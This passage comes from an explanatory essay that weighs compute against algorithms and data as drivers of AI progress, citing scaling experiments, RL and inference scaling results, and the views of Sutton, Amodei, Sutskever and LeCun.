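The usual estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, so it covers both LSTMs and Transformers. If it includes the whole 63% effect, new methods and data would account for a factor of 3/1.63, or about 1.8, a year, and the rest would be due to compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, compute's share of past progress would then rise from 58% to about 77%. The true adjustment could be smaller, because nobody has measured how much of the effect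 the estimate includes.

### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The largest training runs in the study used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in a slope becomes a large one. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The first version of the paper gave a gain above 20,000, partly because it extrapolated further, to about 10²³ FLOP.

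The slope for LSTMs is probably the weakest part of the analysis. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size might have produced a steeper LSTM line. But they cite a 2021 study of speech that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, though some other studies found little change in slope between architectures.

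The reconstruction may also understate scale-dependence. It treats mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, Forethought, 2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstruction's total to about 12,000, much closer to the figure that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

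The gains from more recent architectural changes look modest, even in larger experiments. In one comparison in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a modified Transformer needed about a quarter less compute than a plain one near 10²⁰ FLOP, a 1.34-fold efficiency gain. Some of the variants saved more training time as the runs grew, so their benefits may also depend on scale, but they are far less important than the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

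None of this covers post-training, which has produced many of the recent improvements. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent as well, because it rewards successful attempts, and a model that almost never succeeds produces little to reward. But he stresses that nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

### Improvements that work at any scale

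Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that the largest advances depend on compute. They call an advance "compute-independent" if it helps about equally in small and large training runs, and "compute-dependent" if it helps little or does harm in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain from training compute figures published in 2017. The best earlier system for translating English into French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a more than 20-fold gain in efficiency. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a group of older models that had used 50 times as much compute.

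*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a member of the research team, describes the team's experiments on small versions of GPT-2. In a model with 165 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Better methods can therefore improve models even on a small, fixed budget. However, FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so part of the gain may not be a saving of compute in the strict sense.

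The experiments are much weaker evidence about compute-dependent advances. The team tested only one, multi-query attention, and it brought no gain in training. As a reader noted in reply to Josephson's post, developers use this method to save memory when running a trained model, and the experiment did not measure that saving. The claim that the Transformer gives larger gains at larger scale therefore rested on published results until Gundlach and colleagues tested it directly.

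The same reader objected to Josephson's conclusion that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. The original papers on the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all relied on runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times smaller than today's frontier runs. The objection is good because a method that helps most in a huge run can still show its promise in small ones, if researchers test it at several sizes and compare how quickly results improve with compute. In reply to a similar point, Josephson says the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which few outsiders can afford.

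### The case for better data

Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's review that software improves tenfold a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced this gain, because the two models are built in fairly similar ways. He suggests that better data and scale-dependent improvements could explain it. He thinks both are important, but he is not sure that the numbers fully add up for either. He says the best argument he knows for the role of data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

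Millidge's main example in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a newer family of models from Alibaba. He describes their architecture and training set-up as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge quantities of synthetic text (text written by other models), much of it mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so some of the improvement came from extra training compute.

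Developers have improved data in several other ways. They filter out bad web pages, pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build environments for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a shopping website in which a model can practise placing orders. Millidge points out that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending suggests that developers value the data highly, but it does not measure how much compute the data saves.

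Much of the new training data resembles the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than newer models, but no benchmark covers these. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency may therefore come from training for particular tasks rather than from general improvement, although those are often the tasks users care about.

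Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

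At the largest budget, switching from 2019 to 2025 data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 model recipe had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains when they are added on a logarithmic scale. But the gains overlap. Patel and Han found that data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44. Multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total, as it did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

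The two teams' results are mostly compatible, although they look contradictory. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination. Their results therefore exclude the gains from adopting the Transformer and from improving that balance, the two changes that dominate the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. That reconstruction, however, included no experiments on data. Together, the results suggest that the Transformer was the main source of gains over the whole period since 2012, and that data has mattered more than refinements to the Transformer since 2019.

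The estimate for data is less certain at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other, although the same paper claimed a factor of 10 for its own new dataset. Patel and Han themselves expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times. Tillman cites a study concluding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks as training runs grow, unlike the gain from the Transformer, which increases.

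Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, expert answers or reinforcement-learning environments, which could still be very valuable to large models. They also warn that model research may have contributed more than their figures show, because much of it went into keeping huge training runs stable, a benefit that an experiment on small models does not measure.

### How distillation hides compute

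Some of the gain from better data really comes from compute used on another model. Researchers normally count only the operations used to train the model they are studying. If a developer distils that model from a larger one, they leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and the saving looks like algorithmic progress.

Suppose, using the DistilBERT figures, that the teacher took 100 units of compute to train and the student took 3, with almost the same capabilities. By the usual method, the compute needed has fallen 33-fold. But a developer who starts with nothing must train both models, which takes 103 units and saves no training compute. Distillation does save compute if one teacher is used to train many students. With ten students, the total is 130 units, or 13 for each model.

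Synthetic text works in a similar way. A strong model may write millions of worked solutions, and developers may discard most of them before training a smaller model on the rest. The compute used to train the strong model and generate the solutions isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Epoch AI's review makes this point and concludes that understating training compute inflates the measured efficiency gain.

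Distillation should distort measures of catch-up progress most, because the best model in the world has no better model to learn from. But it may also have some effect at the frontier. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3, one of its reasoning models, partly on the outputs of the larger GPT-4.5. A developer could also train an enormous model only as a teacher and never release it, and outsiders would then mistake the gains from its compute for algorithmic progress.

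But hidden compute cannot explain all algorithmic progress. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If scale-dependent improvements explain most of the measured progress, a halt in the growth of training compute would deprive developers of the direct benefit of larger runs and also keep the gain from their existing methods from growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the historical dependence of algorithmic progress on compute as one reason to doubt that AI research could keep accelerating by itself.

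Tillman uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the size of the effect. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Its doubling time would then have been about 13 months instead of 7. Even the slower rate is too optimistic as a forecast, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

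Better data could keep models improving for longer on a fixed stock of chips. People can write better examples and build new practice environments without a larger training run. Better data could also explain why models improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection. Synthetic text would keep improving only as long as the models that write it improve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limits on data would slow even research done by AI systems, but argues that they would not stop it from accelerating.

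The past may also be a poor guide to a world with fixed compute, because developers chose their methods while expecting compute to grow. A laboratory that expects to have several times as many chips next year has good reason to favour methods that work best at scale and neglect others. If compute stopped growing, its researchers would look for different methods and might find ways to use less compute that nobody had looked for before.

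Some evidence counts against this hopeful view. Academics have always had small budgets and good reason to look for methods that suit small budgets, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than computer hardware did. But they tested methods that survived into modern large models, so they would have missed a technique that works well only in small ones.

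US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips and performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues. The shortage may well have pushed DeepSeek to be more efficient. But Josephson classifies its most important methods, including mixture of experts, as compute-dependent, so even a laboratory short of chips relied on techniques that work best in large training runs.

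Tillman concludes, more cautiously, that scale-dependence makes the past a less reliable guide in both directions. Progress could slow sharply once compute stops growing, but by then there may also be enough compute to make it worthwhile to use methods that nobody has yet been able to test.

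## Why do some experts expect compute to remain the main driver?

Experts who expect compute to remain the main driver of AI progress point to the field's history, the new uses developers keep finding for compute, the chance to use it in place of scarce human data, and the economics of cheaper AI. These are good reasons to expect developers to use far more compute and get better models as a result, but weaker reasons to expect compute to contribute more than better methods, because nearly every gain the experts cite also depended on a new method.

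### The bitter lesson and the "big blob of compute"

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing compute had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, and on a fixed computer the quickest way to improve a program is to add what experts know about the task. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a research project takes, and methods that can use it then overtake the hand-built ones.

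Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but now let neural networks learn what to look for. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem able to use any amount of compute.

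Dario Amodei had reached much the same view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with seven factors:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
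- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable, so that larger runs do not break down.

Despite the hypothesis's name, two of its seven factors are about data and three are about training design. Amodei is therefore claiming that compute is the main ingredient of a fairly simple recipe, not that it can replace the other factors. He runs a company that spends most of its money on compute, so he has both a commercial interest in the hypothesis and unusually good evidence about it.

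The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). A problem with the historical argument is that Sutton's general methods were human discoveries. Someone had to invent self-play and the statistical models that won the speech competition. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks still have convolution built in, and convolution depends on the human insight that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton also writes that progress came when compute became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took algorithmic research.

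Sutton accepts this. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview, he says AI does need "fancy algorithms", but ones that scale with computation. On this reading, the bitter lesson is advice about which algorithms to look for and does not rank compute above algorithms. That fits the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, in which the better method gained much more from extra compute. It also fits the regressions that attribute most of GPT-4.5's performance to compute, since those compare models that all used the Transformer.

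The lesson is also hard to apply to a single decade. Sutton was writing about the long run, and the victory in Go came two decades after the one in chess. His explanation relies on computing becoming cheaper, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from companies spending more, and no trend like Moore's law guarantees that their spending will keep growing.

Sutton himself doubts that today's language models are the scalable method he had in mind. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet, and that they also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Such systems might need enormous amounts of compute, or much less. According to Sequoia Capital, the company Sutton co-founded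 is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei, arguing that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and people learn from far fewer. He tentatively suggests that training is partly like the evolution of the human brain, while a model's use of the text in front of it is closer to human learning. He suspects that the puzzle doesn't matter in practice. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, but GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and began to do tasks it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers add more kinds of task.

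### How developers turn more compute into better reasoning

Even if larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains, developers may find other ways to use compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Amodei describing this as a regular pattern. From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled up training on internet text. In 2024 they began to scale up reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length before answering.

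In a typical set-up, the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and a program checks each one. If four are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the average score and the model learns nothing from that problem. Most of the computation goes into writing and checking answers, so developers can use more compute by having the model make more attempts.

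Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tested each model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The tenfold increases in compute just before and just after C_mid therefore each add 41% of the possible gain, but the next one adds only 8%.

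For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small mismatches between the software that writes answers and the software that adjusts the weights. No amount of extra compute would have taken the uncorrected version that far. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

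Companies report steadier gains. Meta found that the success rate of its Muse Spark model on training tasks followed a "log-linear" curve, in which every tenfold increase in training steps brings the same gain. The model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) describes similar climbs for its MAI-Thinking-1 model over many thousands of steps. However, the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of training steps, so these results do not show how far away the ceiling is.

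Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a straight line with an S-shaped curve. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

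The same experiments raise doubts about how much of the gain is new ability. Reinforcement learning usually raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, training seems to have made the model more reliable at what it could already do but less likely to find some rarer solutions. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost never solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

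Developers can also spend more compute on inference. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a very simple method called budget forcing. If the model is about to stop reasoning too soon, the software suppresses the marker that ends its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue. The accuracy of s1-32B, a model trained on examples of reasoning, rose as budget forcing made it reason for longer. But according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra reasoning helps most when it produces different approaches and there is a reliable way to judge them. Otherwise the model may only repeat its mistakes.

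How much inference compute can achieve also depends on whether a model benefits from reasoning for longer than it did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) considers a model whose reasoning during training never exceeded 100,000 tokens. Its answers might stop improving beyond that length, or they might keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving in this way, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields.

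Tillman measures extrapolation from an amount of compute, N, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. The extrapolation "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The "slope" is the model's gain beyond N divided by the gain that the trend below N predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 50% to 70% at 100 times N, and the model reaches 60%, the slope is 0.5. Outsiders can rarely calculate either number, because companies do not publish how much compute they used on each training task.

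If extrapolation works well, a customer with a very hard problem can get a better answer by paying for more inference compute, without waiting for a larger training run. That would make compute more valuable, but the customer would have to pay again for the next problem.

### Ord's objection that the gains cost too much

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that recurring costs of this kind are a serious obstacle. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

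Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. The rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. The rounded scores alone would give about 4,300 times, but a later chart supports the higher figure: across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. He combines this with older estimates of how inference compares with pre-training:

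| Improvement | Increase needed in inference compute | Increase needed in reinforcement-learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 at equal reasoning length | 3× | 10× |
| From about 20% to 80% on AIME | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation, or 100× the pre-training compute | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

These increases added little to total training compute at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concludes that developers will soon have to rely on longer reasoning, which increases the compute needed for every answer instead of the one-off compute needed for training.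 He adds that this gives a model more time to think without making it more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results but disputes how large the cost burden is and how long it will last. The charts behind the 10,000-fold figure have few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original version. Better methods can also make results improve faster as compute grows. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

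Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

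Such savings come partly from distilling large models into smaller ones and from newer chips that do more arithmetic for the same money. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes software that keeps the instructions and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards the middle, which can make existing models three times as fast with no loss of performance. Meta penalised Muse Spark during training for using too many reasoning tokens, according to the article *Life After Llama*. Higher bills can also have a harmless cause. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which take more compute.

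Epoch AI's answer is convincing about the cost of existing capabilities, but less so about the cost of new ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a fixed benchmark score had fallen very fast, yet much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, so the best available results remain expensive. Epoch AI itself warns that small, distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured savings may be too large. And because most of the savings come from better software, they are stronger evidence that AI will keep improving than that compute will provide most of the improvement.

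### Making training data with compute

Language models have learned mostly from text written by people, and the supply of such text grows slowly. If developers can use compute to generate useful training examples, a shortage of human data need not stop them from benefiting from more chips. The clearest precedent is Go programs that learned by playing against themselves. The rules determine the winner, so a program can produce as many scored games as its compute allows.

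Reinforcement learning similarly produces new training material for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues started with 48,000 problems. In each of 200 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million checked answers, or up to 27 billion tokens of new material. They also trained models on 40,000 solutions selected from a larger model's answers.

The compute needed to generate a correct example depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of four, a correct solution takes four attempts on average. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a correct solution takes 2,500 times as much compute. Compute is therefore an efficient substitute for human examples of tasks the model can nearly do, but a very inefficient one for tasks well beyond it. As the model improves, it can produce correct solutions to more problems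 with the same amount of compute.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. His colleague Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which examples are worth generating. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, developers would need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's errors.

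This is a strong objection to the idea that compute alone can replace human data, since human expertise remains a bottleneck, but a weaker one to the importance of compute. Sutton prefers systems that learn from what happens when they act, and Patel suggested to him that supporters of language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience. They disagree with Sutton mainly about whether a language model is a good place to start.

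Amodei has a narrower doubt. He told Patel he was 90% confident that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Part of his remaining uncertainty was about tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He is nearly sure that models will manage these too, because Anthropic already sees skills carry over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't.

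In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others. On many tasks, one of two models trained on the same problems improved while the other got worse. These models had 12 and 14 billion parameters and trained on a narrow range of problems, so the results don't refute Amodei's claim about much larger models with broader training. But they show that using compute to train on checkable problems doesn't automatically improve a model's other skills.

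### When cheaper AI increases spending on compute

Epoch AI argued that when better algorithms make AI cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending on compute goes up. Efficient models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had led many commentators to predict that demand for chips would fall, because developers could do the same work with fewer.

Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is ε and the price is P, the quantity they buy is proportional to P^(−ε). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to P^(1−ε). A lower price therefore increases spending when ε is above 1 and reduces it when ε is below 1.

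Suppose an AI service checks a million contracts a year for $4 each, and its only cost is compute. A better algorithm then does the same work with a quarter of the compute, and the price falls to $1.

| Elasticity of demand | Contracts checked | Total spending | Change in compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 million | $2 million | Halved |
| 1.0 | 4 million | $4 million | None |
| 1.5 | 8 million | $8 million | Doubled |

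With an elasticity of 0.5, customers check twice as many contracts, but each needs only a quarter of the compute, so the company needs half as many chips. With an elasticity of 1.5, they check eight times as many, and the company needs twice as many chips. If the price had fallen because chips became cheaper, compute use would have risen in every row, since each contract would still need the same number of operations.

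Economists sometimes call the higher-spending case the Jevons paradox, after a pattern in energy use. Epoch AI warns against relying on the comparison, because most studies find that efficiency gains in modern energy markets reduce total use. It prefers to look at the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily AI can replace other goods and services. If this is above 1, AI's share of all spending rises as AI gets cheaper. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity is nearly the same as the one in the example.

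Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but that share then declined even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. It has kept rising, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. This growth contradicts the claim that better algorithms must reduce spending, but it doesn't measure how strongly demand responds to price. Models also gained new abilities and investors became more optimistic over the same period, so spending might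 have risen even if prices had stayed the same.

Demand for AI could also become saturated. Once everyone has a good assistant for routine tasks, a more efficient algorithm would mostly reduce the number of chips needed to run those assistants. Epoch AI replies that AI differs from phones because it may replace human labour, for which demand is far larger. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if businesses spent as much on compute as they now spend on workers, spending on compute would rise a hundredfold. This reply depends on AI becoming able to do most jobs, which is one of the points experts disagree about.

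Distillation mainly helps companies catch up, but the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 should also improve the largest models, according to Epoch AI. That gives the richest laboratories a reason to do even larger training runs. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, disputes the claim that a chip shortage helps by forcing developers to innovate. It points out that companies are buying as many chips as they can. If scarcity were an advantage overall, it argues, they would be selling their chips, and universities would be producing more and more of the new algorithms.

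Higher spending on compute still does not make compute the main driver of progress. In the last row of the table, spending on compute doubles and the service checks eight times as many contracts. The extra compute contributes a factor of two and the better algorithm a factor of four, so the algorithm accounts for two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

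## Why do others expect new methods to matter more than scale?

Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Sara Hooker expect the next big advances in AI to come from new methods rather than larger versions of today's models. Their reasons differ, and only Hooker clearly predicts that the best systems will need less compute. Laboratories with few chips have stayed within months of the leaders, which gives these critics some support. But those laboratories have not overtaken the leaders, and they have benefited from methods that richer laboratories paid to develop.

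### Sutskever's new age of research

Sutskever helped create AlexNet and GPT-3, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company that has raised $3 billion. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

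Sutskever's explanation is partly about investment. Pre-training gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because putting more compute and data into a larger neural network produced a better model, whereas paying researchers to look for ideas might produce nothing. But the data for pre-training is finite. Sutskever also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, though he agrees it would make a difference.

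He had announced a similar change a year earlier. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". In the later version, he places most of the 2010s in the age of research. His periods are therefore best read as a loose description of what excited researchers at the time.

Reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to separate the two ages. In the usual method, a model gets a score only after it produces a solution, which may take hundreds of thousands of steps, and the training program applies that score to every step. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate how well the work is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that recognised a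 dead end after 1,000 steps could learn from it immediately.

Sutskever says a model could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly. Adding a value function is therefore a clear case of a compute-equivalent gain, in which the same chips produce more learning. He says it is unclear whether to call such a change scaling or a better use of resources.

Sutskever also argues that researchers can test an important idea without the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he thinks had about the computing power of two of today's chips. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence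 has raised in total. Sutskever replied that large companies split their compute among many projects.

Even so, he thinks more compute helps in building the best system, especially when every company uses the same approach. In his view, good ideas are scarce, but once someone finds the right one, compute helps determine who builds the best version. His forecast is about the next breakthrough, so compute could still drive much of the progress that follows.

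Sutskever predicts that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out" and that a system able to learn as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He expects AI companies to earn enormous revenue even if their progress stalls, so high revenue would not prove him wrong.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in computer vision, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. He makes a stronger claim than Sutskever. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models was "just not going to happen". In September 2026 he still held that they were not a viable path, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

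LeCun wants to build systems around a "world model", which predicts how the world will change after an action. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Brown University (2026) reports that he wants such systems to learn from video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text.

Yann LeCun's proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns its input into a more abstract representation and predicts the representation of what comes next. Because it doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

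At a conference in 2026, LeCun accepted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless for signals such as video or data from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said this is why there are still no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots. A robot that ran on a scaled-up language model and could do housework in an unfamiliar home would therefore be much better evidence against his view than a perfect score on a written mathematics test.

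Even that test might not settle the argument, because leading systems already combine next-word prediction with images and reinforcement learning. If one of them reached human-level ability, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was just a scaled-up language model.

LeCun's case is also mostly about the method. Training a world model on years of video could take at least as much compute as training a language model, so someone could accept everything he says about language models and still expect compute to remain the main driver of progress.

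### How much data do people need?

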